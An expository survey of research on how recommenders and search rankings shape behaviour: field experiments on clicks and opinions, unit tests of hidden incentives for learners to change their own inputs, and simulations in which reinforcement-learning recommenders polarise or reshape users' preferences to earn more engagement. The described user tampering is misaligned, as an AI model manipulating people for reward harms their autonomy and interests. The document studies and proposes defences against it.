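Suppose a platform measures how many minutes a day people spend on one genre of video. A new ranking would raise one viewer's time from 10 minutes to 16 and lower another's from 20 to 16. The average change is 5 minutes, counting increases and decreases alike. The platform's power over viewing time is at least 5 minutes, but another action might have a larger effect, so any single experiment gives only a lower bound. The figure applies only to the chosen outcome, and a platform can have great power over clicks but little over opinions. It also doesn't measure whether the change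 is good for anyone.

Hardt and colleagues prove that the most a platform can gain by steering users, compared with fitting its current data, is proportional to its performative power, so a platform with no power gains nothing by steering. They also study a market in which adapting to a firm's model is a burden on participants. A monopoly has the most power because people will accept any burden up to the value of the service. Two firms that offer perfect substitutes may have none because people can switch. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that Morgenstern made a similar observation in 1928, when he distinguished a monopoly forecast from several competing ones.

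### Swapping search results

In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service. Google's search algorithm had moved rival services down the page and shown Google's own in an eye-catching box. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. Outsiders cannot alter Google's algorithm, so Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024, *An engine not a camera*) built a browser extension called Powermeter to measure how many clicks such changes divert.

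The extension rearranges a results page in about 40 milliseconds, before the user sees it. For each Google search, it randomly chose the original page or one of six alternatives, which swapped two of the top three results, hid advertisements or shopping boxes, or did both. It recorded the position of each click but not the query. The researchers personally recruited 85 people, who used the extension in their everyday searches from September 2023 to January 2024. After discarding each person's first four days and any pages that the extension could not read reliably, they had 45,625 clicks, 98.9% of them on Google.

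Google's top result normally got 43% of the clicks. In second place it got 24%, and in third place about 16%. The next table covers only searches where Google displayed a shopping box, which were 3.2% of the total. It compares the top result's clicks with those on a page without the added elements:

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the top result |
|---|---|
| Shopping box | 23% |
| Shopping box and advertisements | 44% |
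| Shopping box, and top result moved down one place | 53% |
| Shopping box and advertisements, and top result moved down one place | 66% |

Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average, in every order the researchers tried. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that all of these rankings are therefore close to performatively stable. If a search engine reordered results by their raw clicks, almost any initial order would stay the same. Relevance still mattered, because the result Google ranked first drew more clicks in the top position than the results it ranked second or third did there. Clicks on search results therefore depend on both placement and appeal, as watch time does on a video platform.

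The sample was small and consisted of the researchers' contacts, although the Commission's UK data show a similar effect for a move of two places. More importantly, the analysis assumes that people's response to one search doesn't depend on how the extension arranged their other searches. This allows a comparison between searches by the same person, but it excludes the possibility that people learn from earlier searches. If a search engine ranked good results low for months, people might learn to scroll further or might stop using it. An experiment on Bing that featured in the Commission's case ended after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality. The percentages therefore describe people's immediate response to an occasional change.

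### Do feeds change opinions?

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested whether recommendations change political views in four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. They built a YouTube-like site with real YouTube videos about gun control or the US minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants watched a starting video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video. For others, the recommendations were split evenly between the two sides. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and participants answered questions about their views a week before the session and immediately after it.

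The slanted recommendations raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points for conservatives. If people had picked at random, the difference would have been about 12 points in each case, so the larger supply of like-minded videos is enough to explain the changes. In one experiment, the slanted recommendations also kept moderates who started with a liberal video on the site 7.3 minutes longer.

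Most effects on opinions were too small to distinguish from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where the slanted recommendations moved conservatives by 0.03 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and moved moderates with a conservative starting video by 0.05. A shift of 0.05 is equivalent to one person in five moving one step to the right on every five-point question. Moderates responded more to the starting video itself. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory by assigning people a series of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level, and also found little effect on opinions.

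These results are good evidence against the claim that a single session on a slanted feed radicalises most people. However, the two feeds differed only modestly. A shift of 6 to 12 percentage points over four choices means the slanted version replaced, on average, less than half a video per person.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied a longer exposure on a real platform in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 US users of X to stay for about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, which shows only posts from accounts the user follows. They assigned the feeds at random, so some people kept the one they already used and others had to switch.

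Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. An attitude shift of that size would move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, co-author Philine Widmer calls such effects small by the usual conventions but notes that they appeared after only seven weeks. Party allegiance and hostility between the parties did not change.

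Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to what people did while the algorithm was on. It showed them more posts by political activists, and some users started following conservative activists, whose posts would still appear after a return to the chronological feed. The chronological feeds of people the researchers had moved to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, although this comparison uses a small subsample. Brown and colleagues describe this kind of memory, in which the same feed setting yields different data depending on what came before.

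Memory may also explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no effect on attitudes when it replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. That study only switched the algorithm off. But memory is not the only possible explanation, because X users who had already chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

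In another experiment on X, moving posts hostile to the other party up or down in the algorithmic feed did affect how people felt about that party. An expert commenting for the Science Media Centre suggested that changing the level of animosity in a feed may matter more than changing its ideological mix. The expert also warned against generalising from the experiment, because it measured short-term effects during the most heated phase of the 2024 US election.

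### Why clicks move more than opinions

Exposure can have a large effect on what people click but only a small effect on their opinions. People choose a search result quickly, often with little to tell the options apart, so position can determine which one they click. A view on gun control may rest on years of experience and conversation, so a few videos may not change it much.

Small effects could still add up. In one example from Brown and colleagues, the data move a fixed fraction of the way towards their eventual response in each round. If opinions moved 1% of the way with each day's use, one day would reveal 1% of the eventual effect, and seven weeks would reveal 39%. An effect that was obvious after several years could be undetectable after 23 minutes, but a short experiment would also find almost nothing if the long-term effect were zero. The X experiment measured attitudes only once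 after the switch, so it doesn't show whether the effect was still growing or had levelled off.

None of these experiments tested the full loop in the models, where a system retrains on data from the people it has changed. Powermeter only rearranged pages, and Liu and colleagues took their recommendations from a fixed network of videos. X's algorithm may have adapted to each participant, but the experiment compared two feed settings without varying the retraining. A few thousand participants would also have had little influence on a model that learns from all of X's users.

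Random assignment of individuals also misses effects that reach everyone. People on the chronological feed still read posts by people on the algorithmic one, and creators may adapt their work to what the algorithm promotes, whichever feed their followers use. If so, comparing the two groups could understate the algorithm's effect on the whole platform.

The political surveys measured opinions on public questions, while the models of Jiang and colleagues and of Dean and Morgenstern describe what people want to watch. Someone could become much more interested in watching videos about gun control without changing their view of it. To test those models directly, researchers could assign people to different recommenders for several months, then offer everyone the same varied selection of videos and compare what they choose.

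## Tests of whether a learner exploits its effect on its own inputs

The experiments on feeds and search pages measured how people respond to a system but could not show whether training had favoured the system's influence on them. Krueger and colleagues studied that question in artificial environments where a learner can lower its loss or raise its reward by changing the data it gets next. The idea goes back to a 2019 workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*.

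### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued incentives

An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is revealed if the learner, with enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

Suppose a news site's recommender can predict the clicks of partisan readers more easily than those of moderates. Its accuracy would rise if the moderates left, so there is an incentive to drive them away. A myopic recommender gets no credit for later changes in readership, so the incentive should stay hidden from it. A longer horizon would reveal the incentive, but the recommender still might not pursue it, because predicting which articles drive moderates away may be too hard.

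Developers routinely hide some incentives from models. For example, a model could score higher on a test by memorising the answers, so developers keep the test out of its training data. Memorising would still raise the score, but the model cannot learn to do it.

A learner that does not change its data may therefore lack either the incentive or the ability to do so. To rule out a lack of ability, Krueger and colleagues made their tests so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on individual pieces of code.

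Hiding an incentive to change people's preferences is different from rewarding a system for preserving them. Suppose a good article would persuade a reader to take an interest in economics. A recommender with no incentive to change or preserve preferences gains nothing by causing or preventing this change. A recommender rewarded for preserving preferences would score better by withholding the article. Krueger and colleagues usually prefer the recommender with neither incentive, because people's preferences should be free to change in response to good arguments and evidence.

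However, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, argue that removing the incentive is enough only if the changes a system causes as a side effect are unlikely to be bad. They compare the favourable case to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right spots but stays shut when used as a mallet. A taste that grows each time a video is shown is much less robust, because a system can change it without any incentive to do so.

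### A bad prediction that makes the next one easier

In the first unit test, the learner predicts two random numbers in every round and gets no other information. Both numbers are zero on average, so under squared loss the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero in the next round. Otherwise the first number has variance σ².

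Predicting just over 0.5 instead of zero for the second number adds 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes σ² from the expected loss in the next round. The second number always has a variance of 1, so if σ² is also 1, a learner that always predicts zero has a total expected loss of 2 per round, compared with 1.25 for one that always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number.

Ordinary training should not find the second strategy. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the current round's error, which always pushes the second prediction back towards zero. The strategy reduces the error on a different number one round later, and training never attributes that reduction to the earlier prediction. A learner fails the test to the extent that it predicts more than 0.5.

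### A game against the learner's own last move

The second test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Here the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
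| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

In both rows, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating. But cooperating also raises the next step's reward by 1, whatever the learner does then. A learner that always cooperates therefore earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2.

With a discount factor of γ, cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and adds a discounted reward of γ on the next step, so it raises the total only if γ is above 0.5. A myopic learner should therefore defect. Defecting is the desired behaviour in this test because cooperating means accepting a worse result now to get a better situation later.

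The learner's only parameter sets its probability of defecting, and the learner cannot observe its previous move. Krueger and colleagues trained it with γ = 0, using REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely the more reward follows it. Learners trained this way almost never failed either test.

### How selection among learners reveals the incentive

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a method that Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. Its purpose is to choose hyperparameters, the settings that control training. One example is the learning rate, which determines how far each step of training moves the parameters. The version in the unit tests repeats four steps:

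1. Many learners train in parallel for a fixed number of steps, called the interval.
2. The program scores each learner on the last step of the interval.
3. It replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%, including their parameters and hyperparameters.
4. It makes small random changes to the hyperparameters, and training resumes.

Each learner's ordinary training is the inner loop, and the selection among learners is the outer loop. Jaderberg and colleagues note that the two loops can use different measures. In machine translation, for example, they trained on a standard loss but selected on BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with human translations. But in the unit tests, both loops used the same loss or reward, so the outer loop did not introduce a new goal.

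Selection can favour cooperation even though every step of the inner loop pushes against it. Imagine 100 learners playing the game, half of which cooperate 90% of the time and half 10% of the time. On any given step, the expected numbers of learners with each reward are:

| Reward | Usually cooperate | Usually defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| −1/2 | 0.5 | 40.5 |
| −1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

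The top 20 learners are the nine with a reward of 1/2, who come equally from both groups, and 11 with a reward of 0, nearly all of whom usually cooperate. Of the bottom 20, nine come equally from both groups and nearly all of the other 11 usually defect. After one round of copying, about 61 of the 100 learners usually cooperate. The inner loop then pushes all of them towards defecting until the next selection.

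The inner loop compares moves within a given situation, where defecting always earns more. Selection compares whole learners, each in a situation that its own earlier moves created. The same happens in the prediction test. Random targets make the learners' predictions fluctuate, and learners whose predictions have recently gone above 0.5 have a smaller error on the first number.

As Krueger and colleagues expected, learners failed more often when the interval was shorter, because selection had more opportunities to counteract the inner loop. They also failed more often in larger populations, which are more likely to include a learner that cooperates unusually often. In the game, which was run with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, population-based training produced cooperation only when the population was large enough and the interval short enough.

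### A longer horizon or a correlation

Selection can add up rewards over a longer horizon than the inner loop, but this cannot fully explain the failures, because learners also failed when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest a second mechanism, shown in the table above. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its current reward is likely to be higher.

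The paper's appendix illustrates this with five learners that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector earns 1/2, so selection copies it over one of the others. On the next step, the copy earns 1/2 and the original earns −1/2. The payoffs imply that this cycle soon ends, although according to the appendix it repeats. One step later, both defectors earn −1/2 while the three cooperators earn 0, so selection replaces the defectors one after the other.

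By the same reasoning, selection after every step can maintain cooperation but does not easily start it. If one of five defectors switches to cooperating, it earns −1 on its first move and selection replaces it immediately. In the actual experiment, the learners started with random probabilities, so about half leaned towards cooperating.

Krueger and colleagues ran two control experiments to separate the two mechanisms. In the first, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over the interval. Learners now failed only if the interval was longer than one step. This fits the horizon explanation, because a total over two steps includes both the 1/2 that a learner loses by cooperating and the 1 that it gains. It also shows that the problem can arise without copying the best learners.

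### A myopic learner that fails without selection

The second control had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. With γ = 0, the estimate is the average reward that has immediately followed the action. The learner chose at random 10% of the time and otherwise took the action with the highest estimate. In three of the five runs in the main results, it continued to cooperate 80–90% of the time.

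While cooperating has the higher estimate, the learner cooperates on 95% of its moves, because half of its random choices are also to cooperate. While defecting has the higher estimate, it defects on 95% of its moves. The expected rewards in the two phases are:

| Phase | Reward for defecting | Reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly cooperating | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Mostly defecting | −0.45 | −0.95 |

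Defecting is better by 1/2 in both phases. But most of the learner's cooperative moves come from the first phase and most of its defections from the second, so its overall averages for the two actions can be equal. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a difference within groups disappears or reverses in the combined data.

The learner can then alternate between phases of cooperating and defecting. During a cooperative phase, each occasional defection usually earns 1/2, which raises the average for defecting until it exceeds the average for cooperating. The learner then defects repeatedly, and each defection after the first usually earns −1/2. This lowers the average for defecting until the learner returns to cooperating.

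In the failed runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07, which fits this explanation. Defections average −0.07 if 43% of them follow a cooperative move, and cooperative moves average −0.07 if 7% of them follow a defection. The learner must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back, so these percentages imply that it cooperates about six times as often as it defects, or 86% of the time.

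REINFORCE avoids this problem because it adjusts the current probability of defecting instead of comparing averages from different phases. As long as that probability changes slowly, the learner's previous move gives almost no information about its current one.

Q-learning's failure looks less common in the appendix. Across 30 runs, including the original five, 10 failed. All of them had an unusual starting point, with an artificial memory of earning −1/2 by defecting after a defection, and with the previous move set to cooperation. Without such a starting point, the learner always came to defect. However, some failures lasted for 50,000 steps, so they were not just a brief stage of early training.

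### Swapping the learners' environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. Each of N learners starts in its own copy of the environment and moves to the next copy after each step. As long as there are more copies than steps in an interval, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection.

With context swapping, a learner that cooperates still loses 1/2, but the extra reward of 1 goes to the competing learner that plays that copy of the game next. Swapping also removes the correlation that misled Q-learning, because the previous move in each copy now comes from a different learner.

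Swapping lowered both cooperation and failures in the prediction test to nearly their levels without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. This may be because repeated copying fills a small population with near-identical learners, so the benefit of cooperating often goes to a learner's own copy. In the Q-learning tests with swapping, no learner came to cooperate most of the time.

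### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues then built a simple news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article in the top position, and the user clicks on an article. The recommender, a small neural network, learns to predict the clicks.

The recommendation changes future data by making the user's type more loyal to the site, in proportion to its interest in the top article, and more interested in that type of article. The chance that the next visitor is of type x is proportional to e^(g_x), where g_x is the type's loyalty, so a type whose loyalty is 3 higher than another's visits about 20 times as often. More visits lead to more loyalty, much as more patrols lead to more crime records in the urn model. After a few hundred steps, nearly all the visitors typically belonged to a single type.

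The researchers compared 20 learners that used population-based training with 20 that did not, and repeated the comparison 20 times. The training selected learners by prediction accuracy every ten steps. Accuracy improved faster with selection, but the user base and users' interests also changed faster, and interests ended up further from where they started.

Better predictions could explain part of this without any incentive to change users, because showing people their favourite topic more often strengthens their interest in it. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders with selection caused more change than those without it, while at low accuracy they caused less. The researchers infer that only relatively strong learners could exploit the incentive. However, the comparison cannot fully separate cause from effect, because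 visitors are also easier to predict when they are all alike.

The results held for other settings only if the initial mix of users was roughly even and the user base changed faster than users' interests did.

In a more direct test, Farquhar and colleagues reran a slightly modified version of the simulation with 100 random seeds and changed only how they scored recommenders for selection. In one version, they scored each recommender as if users still had their original preferences, so having changed those preferences didn't improve its score. Preferences drifted less than under ordinary selection, and accuracy was comparable. This is good evidence that ordinary selection had been rewarding some of the drift. But even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because users always became more interested in whatever they saw.

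In the news simulation, context swapping had no significant effect on the amount of change when Krueger and colleagues combined it with selection, and it mainly slowed learning when they used it alone. They think it is unsuitable here because the copies of the site develop different audiences, so a recommender that has learned about one audience may be wrong about the next.

In the 100-seed version, swapping reduced preference drift at first but increased it later. Farquhar and colleagues explain that moving between audiences works like regularisation, so the recommenders eventually became more accurate and showed users their favourite topics more often. They also note that each recommender eventually returns to every audience, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

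### How much the tests say about real systems

These learners were tiny. The one in the game had a single parameter, and the recommender had one hidden layer of 100 units. Every environment also included, by design, an opportunity to change the data, so the tests don't measure how often real systems have such an opportunity or how much they could gain from it. They do show that an outer loop can change what a learner does without any change in its reward or environment.

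The argument about selection doesn't depend on the size of the learners. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Suppose selection multiplies the frequency of each member of a population by a weight ω, and each member has a fixed amount s of some trait. The average amount of the trait then changes by

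ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance between the weight and the trait. The trait spreads if it tends to occur in members with a high weight, even if the selection criterion doesn't measure it. In the example with 100 learners, ω is 2 for each learner that selection copies, 0 for each one it replaces and 1 for the rest. The covariance is 0.11, which is the rise in the share of usual cooperators from 50% to 61%.

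Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a language model with half a billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning to train it on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were correct at least half the time during training, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate set of questions. The equation closely predicted this change. The experiment supports the general point that training can strengthen behaviour that merely accompanies reward. It did not test auto-induced distributional shift, because the model's answers did not affect its later questions.

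Selection could also make short horizons less protective in real recommenders than they seem. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), most recommenders at the time optimised engagement only myopically. Suppose a platform gives several versions their own groups of users for some months, then keeps the version with the most accurate predictions. It may select a version that made its users more predictable, even if every version was trained myopically. With only a few versions and infrequent comparisons, however, the platform would resemble the small populations and long intervals in which the unit tests found little effect.

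Little follow-up has been published apart from the study by Farquhar and colleagues. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has shared code that replicates parts of the prisoner's dilemma test, but nobody appears to have published results from running it on a language model. One of the test's creators suggested doing so in *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS* (hidden incentives for auto-induced distributional shift).

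The test is hard to apply to a language model because it evaluates learning algorithms, and the model has already finished its main training. Researchers could describe the game in a prompt, but the result might depend heavily on the wording. According to the post, it is more straightforward to fine-tune the model on the game with myopic reinforcement learning and see whether it still cooperates. Cooperation would be ambiguous, because the model might be imitating far-sighted people in its training text. A capable model might also recognise the test, since the original paper is probably in its training data.

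## Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning: changing users to earn more reward

In most of the unit tests, myopic learners exploited their influence only when an outer loop made later results count. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning with a long horizon can do this without an outer loop, because its training counts later rewards directly, including any earned by changing the user.

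Rewarding a recommender for engagement is enough to train it to change users, provided that some preferences produce more engagement than others and that recommendations can move people towards them. The operator doesn't have to specify that change as a goal. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) suggests two reasons why some preferences might produce more engagement. A platform may have more content for some tastes, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

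The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the argument more strongly in *Human Compatible*, where he wrote that the way to maximise clicks is to change users' preferences so that they become more predictable (quoted in the blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, 2021). His argument applies only to an algorithm that maximises clicks over time, not to a myopic one.

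### The path through the user

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) call this behaviour user tampering in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, first posted in 2021. They analyse it with a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows from causes to effects and separate markings for the system's decisions and its rewards.

A diagram of a recommender needs a variable for the user's actual interests, as well as the recommendations, the record of the user's clicks, and the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate why with two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. The platform has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The platform never observes users'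 actual interests, but its recommendations may change them.

With this variable added, a recommendation can affect reward by two routes:

- recommendation → click record → reward
- recommendation → user's interests → later click record → later reward

The designer intends the system to use the first route. Through the second, the system could earn more reward by changing the user's interests. The diagram shows only that this route exists, and whether it raises the reward depends on how people respond. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if changing the user's interests would raise the expected reward. A trained system "exploits" it if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on interests.

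### Thirty political posts

To see whether a standard algorithm would exploit user tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Each click earns a reward of 1. The five simulated users start with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
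|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Posts from the opposing side polarise users. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages above 1, up to a maximum chance of 0.75. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users, while the centrist never changes.

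Suppose the factor is always 1.1. If the recommender shows the strong-left user only left-wing posts, the expected total is 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If it shows seven right-wing posts first, those posts bring only 0.7 expected clicks, but the chance of a click on a left-wing post rises to 0.75. The remaining 23 posts, all left-wing, then bring 17.25 expected clicks, for a total of about 18. A myopic recommender would never show a right-wing post, because doing so loses 0.3 expected clicks immediately and adds only 0.04 to each later left-wing post, so it takes eight more posts to make up the loss.

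Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning recommender with a discount factor of 0.999. It had data on how many posts it had shown from each source and how many of them the user had clicked on, but not on the user's type. They chose basic Q-learning over the deep version that large platforms would use, because the basic version provably converges to the best policy. A deep learner might have converged to a harmless policy even if tampering earned more reward.

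They then tested the trained recommender 10,000 times on each user. With the two left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them, and in the second half mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist user mostly centrist posts, as expected if it had learned that this user could not be polarised. Retraining produced a similar policy each time, and the three phases also appeared with new users, such as one who started with a 0.5 chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 0.05 chance of clicking on centrist or right-wing ones.

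A recommender that only matched posts to people would have no reason to show a left-wing user a long run of right-wing posts after identifying the user's politics. The simulation is therefore clear evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a recommender that earns more reward by changing its users.

It is less clear how much reward the tampering added. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the recommender with a crude baseline that picks sources at random for the first ten posts and then always shows the source with the highest click rate. The baseline earned similar rewards, but it also accidentally polarised users, because about three of its ten random posts would come from the opposing side. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a recommender could earn without polarising anyone, though Kasirzadeh and Evans take it as a sign that policies without tampering can do about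 as well.

The polarisation rule simplifies a finding that seeing many posts from the other side can make social media users more partisan. In the simulation, the effect never wears off and always makes people click more on their own side's posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans say they aimed to test whether a learner would exploit such an effect, rather than to model polarisation in detail.

### A simulation where changing beliefs earns nothing

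*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis inspired by this work, reports a different result with a deep Q-learner. Each simulated user has a political belief between −1 and 1. Content close to that belief pulls it towards the content, and distant content pushes it away. Users who see too much content they dislike may leave.

The learner rewarded only for clicks and user retention changed users' beliefs little on average. Users clicked on 60% of its recommendations, compared with 61% for a simple hand-written rule. Sparr also trained a learner that was rewarded only for clicks on far-left or far-right content. It pushed most users towards the two extremes, often by showing them milder content first until they were engaged, but its click rate was slightly lower, at 59%.

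The similar click rates explain why the first learner mostly left beliefs alone. In Sparr's simulation, people click most on content that matches their belief, and the highest possible click rate is the same for every belief, extreme or moderate. Shifting someone's belief therefore loses clicks during the shift and gains none afterwards. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, however, polarised users click nearly twice as often. Whether a long horizon rewards tampering on a real platform thus depends on whether some of the tastes the platform can produce are worth more to it than the tastes its users already have.

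### Why remedies for reward tampering do not carry over

Changing users to get more clicks resembles reward-function tampering, in which an agent alters how its own reward is calculated. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most remedies proposed for that problem don't work here. The recommender changes the user, who is part of its environment, but not its reward function, since a click is still worth 1.

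In the usual account of reward-function tampering, the agent cannot affect the intended reward rule, which is hidden from it, but it works from an estimate of that rule that it can corrupt. Three of the proposed remedies remove the incentive to corrupt the estimate, but only if the hidden rule does not directly affect what the agent observes next. For a recommender, the hidden quantity is the user's interests, which directly affect the next click. The operator could meet the condition only by leaving clicks out of the recommender's observations, and then the recommender could not learn which recommendations succeed.

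A fourth remedy doesn't have this requirement. The operator models the user's preferences and rewards the recommender for the engagement that the model predicts, whatever the user does. This is close to what Farquhar and colleagues did in the news simulation, where they knew everyone's original preferences. But on a real platform, a user who became interested in politics independently of the recommender would still be shown very little of it, because the model would be out of date. To avoid this, the operator would need to estimate natural preference evolution, meaning how the person's preferences would have changed had the system taken no action.

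### Predicting a shift before deployment

Carroll and colleagues propose a way to make such estimates from data that platforms already have, and to use them before a new recommender reaches anyone:

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what they chose.
2. Train a neural network to infer each person's current preferences from their history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the network learns by predicting the person's next choice, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices.
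3. Simulate the new recommender. It selects a set of items, the network simulates a choice, and both join the history for the next step. Averaging many runs gives the expected preferences at each later time.
4. Compare these preferences with those under a "safe shift", a change that the operator is willing to trust, and penalise the difference when training the recommender.

Carroll and colleagues use two safe shifts. One is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other, which they call the natural preference shift, is the change that would happen if the user saw randomly selected content.

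As in Dean and Morgenstern's model, tastes and items are arrows of length 1, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. If x_t is the item chosen at time t, u_t the user's preferences under the new recommender and s_t their preferences under the safe shift, the distance between the two is

D = Σ_t E[x_t·u_t − x_t·s_t].

For example, suppose an item scores 0.9 with a user whose preferences the recommender has changed, but would have scored 0.2 with the same user after a safe shift. That item adds 0.7 to the distance. Subtracting a third of each of the two distances from engagement gives the average of three scores, which measure how well the chosen items suit the user's actual, initial and natural preferences.

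### What the penalty changed, and what it cost

Carroll and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated users, because checking the estimates required knowing users' true preferences. These users assume that future feeds will resemble the current one, and their tastes drift towards ones that such feeds would satisfy. Their initial tastes cluster around 130° on a circle. Users whose taste is near 270° choose much less randomly than those near 80°, so they give the recommender more engagement. For example, if half the items match a user's taste exactly and half are at right angles to it, a user at 270° picks a match 98% of the time and a user at 80° only 73% of the time.

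With random content, tastes mostly drifted towards 80°. The long-horizon recommender, with a discount factor of 0.99, drove them towards 270° instead. A myopic recommender pushed them the same way but less strongly, even though its training gave it no credit for doing so. The next table gives the total engagement with the items users chose, scored by each of the three sets of preferences, when the recommenders could train on the true simulated users:

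| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long horizon raised engagement by about 30%, but users ended up choosing items that would have had almost no appeal to them at the start. The penalty prevented most of this shift in preferences, but it reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%, which removed everything the platform had gained from the longer horizon in this simulation. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, which is easier to accept when comparing with the myopic recommender, whose engagement was only 8% higher than that of the recommender with the penalty.

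The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise the scores in the last two columns, so their higher scores there are not independent evidence that the penalty helps users. The penalised long-horizon recommender even served people's initial preferences better than their actual ones, which might irritate someone whose taste had genuinely changed.

### Where the estimates are weakest

The network trained on 7,500 recorded histories of ten steps each. On new histories, it inferred preferences almost as accurately as a calculation that used the true rules for how preferences change. A moderately wrong assumption about how people choose had little effect on the estimates, but a larger error made them worse. The network also predicted fairly well how preferences would change if users were shown random content.

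That is an easy test, however, because much of the recorded data came from feeds that were close to random. The estimates were much less accurate for a recommender that behaved unlike any earlier one, which is when an operator most needs them. For the long-horizon recommender without a penalty, the network estimated scores of 1.28 with initial preferences and 2.05 with natural ones, when the true scores were −0.08 and −1.09. These estimates made the most manipulative recommender look considerably safer than it was. The recorded feeds rarely pushed people persistently in one direction, so the network had few examples of the effects of such pressure.

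The estimates still ranked the recommenders in the right order. When Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders entirely on the network's simulated users, the penalty worked almost as well as before and reduced engagement by 14%. Real logs would come from many different recommenders, which should help. But a platform that has never run a recommender with a long horizon would have no records of its effects.

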